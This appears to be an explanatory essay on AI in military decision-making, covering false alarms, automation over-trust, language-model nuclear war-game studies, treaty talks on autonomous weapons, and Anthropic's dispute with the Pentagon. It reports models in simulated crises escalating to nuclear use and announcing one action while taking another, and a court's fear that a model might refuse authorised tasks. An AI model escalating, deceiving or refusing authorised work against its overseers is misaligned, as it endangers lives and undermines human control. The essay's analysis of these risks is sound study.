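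Petrov reported a false alarm. He later told the journalist David Hoffman that he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new. He was right. Investigators concluded that the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

The system put millions of lives at risk by doing one narrow task badly. How close the world came to war is less certain. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors would have had other information, including ground radar that showed no missiles. Some specialists doubt his superiors would have retaliated on the satellites' evidence alone.

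American systems produced similar false alarms. In November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. In each case, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack.

Modern AI might well have recognised the sunlight, but a more accurate system could be more dangerous if people trust it too much. Suppose an old system gives 20 false alarms in ten years, and officers mistake one in a hundred for a real attack. The expected number of such mistakes is 0.2. If a new system gives only two false alarms in the same period, but officers believe one in five because the system is nearly always right, the expected number doubles to 0.4.

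### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could influence a crisis before anyone gives an order, by summarising intelligence or suggesting options, so several researchers have tested what the models recommend. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. They could also announce one action and take another.

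Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear attack was threatened in 76%. No model chose to give in or withdraw. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only once by a model's deliberate choice. The other two times, the game had randomly replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it was much more aggressive and won 75% of the time.

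Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got results that look very different. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

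Part of the difference comes from the number of choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players chose on each turn, which makes about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. So a model that seems safe when it answers one question may not be safe over a long crisis.

The design of the tests probably explains much of the rest. Payne's games had winners, 12 of the 21 had deadlines, and some instructions said the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues gave the models only five options in the escalation scenarios, two of them nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time. Neither study shows how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

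The models' inconsistency may matter more for anyone who wants their advice. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. The effect of language is harder to excuse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one country has armed its nuclear weapons and no other country has any. Jensen and colleagues report that some models were far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

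These experiments are better at exposing unreliable advice than at predicting wars. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that models aren't human decision-makers and that their behaviour depends on training and instructions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite an earlier war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says no one can currently verify that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophic escalation. A commander who asks a model once and gets a confident answer can't tell whether it would answer differently if asked again.

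### Twenty seconds for each name

An adviser gains de facto authority when people stop checking its advice, as the doctors did in the hospital's second year. Soldiers have even less time to check than doctors do, and they have a reason to defer. An officer who wrongly ignores a warning may lose his ship, but if he follows a false one, he can say he trusted the equipment. Volunteers have followed a faulty robot through smoke with much less at stake than an officer has.

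During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The software had wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide what to do. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, thought that crews had trusted its automation too uncritically. The software was worse than a person at telling a friendly aircraft from a missile, but its classifications still determined which aircraft were shot down.

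People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Crews therefore need to know which of a system's outputs they can rely on, because distrusting machines in general would not prevent such mistakes.

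They also need time to use that knowledge. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems only help analysts. If the officers were right about the error rate, and their quick checks caught one mistake in ten, then 9 of the 99 people they approved from every 100 names would have been wrongly marked.

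Lavender wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person approved each target. Keeping a human involved does little good if that person has no time to disagree, and a little knowledge of AI isn't enough to prevent over-trust. In an experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were more inclined to over-trust it than people who knew nothing or a great deal.

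American policy may make over-trust more dangerous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a new targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such a system, an attack goes ahead even if the person monitoring it isn't paying attention, which can't happen if a person has to start each attack. The doctrine acknowledges the risks of relying on AI alone, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

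### What states have agreed

The laws of war already require anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, though countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had stopped progress towards binding rules at that year's review conference.

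By 2026, supporters of a treaty had made progress. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, said in August that over 70 states were ready to negotiate from a draft prepared by a group of government experts. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

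The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying the text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press.

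The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since negotiators now have a text to produce but governments have not committed to making it law. Supporters of a treaty could write one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

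There is wider agreement on nuclear weapons, but no treaty. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons. These promises are worth having, but they wouldn't prevent a repeat of 1983, when a human was in control and the danger came from a false alarm in the warning system.

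### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, a supplier to the US government, refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the company argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, while the Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military operates.

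In February the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rita Lin, a judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported at the time that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. In August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its views.

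The Pentagon had also acted under a second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, explains that the law in the California case focuses on hostile or malicious conduct, while the one in Washington covers anyone able to disrupt the technology. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

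Neither ruling decided whether AI is good enough to choose whom to kill. The Pentagon objected that Claude might not obey, while Anthropic objected that it might make mistakes, and both can be right. There is good reason for a commander to want equipment that works when he needs it, and for a manufacturer to say so when it knows its product is unreliable. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but that claim doesn't make the product more accurate.

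Anthropic's refusal could do little to stop autonomous weapons, because they can run on much simpler software. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to prepare for a new military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its commander would need the Senate's approval, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for the command may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had issued deadlines for its next stage.
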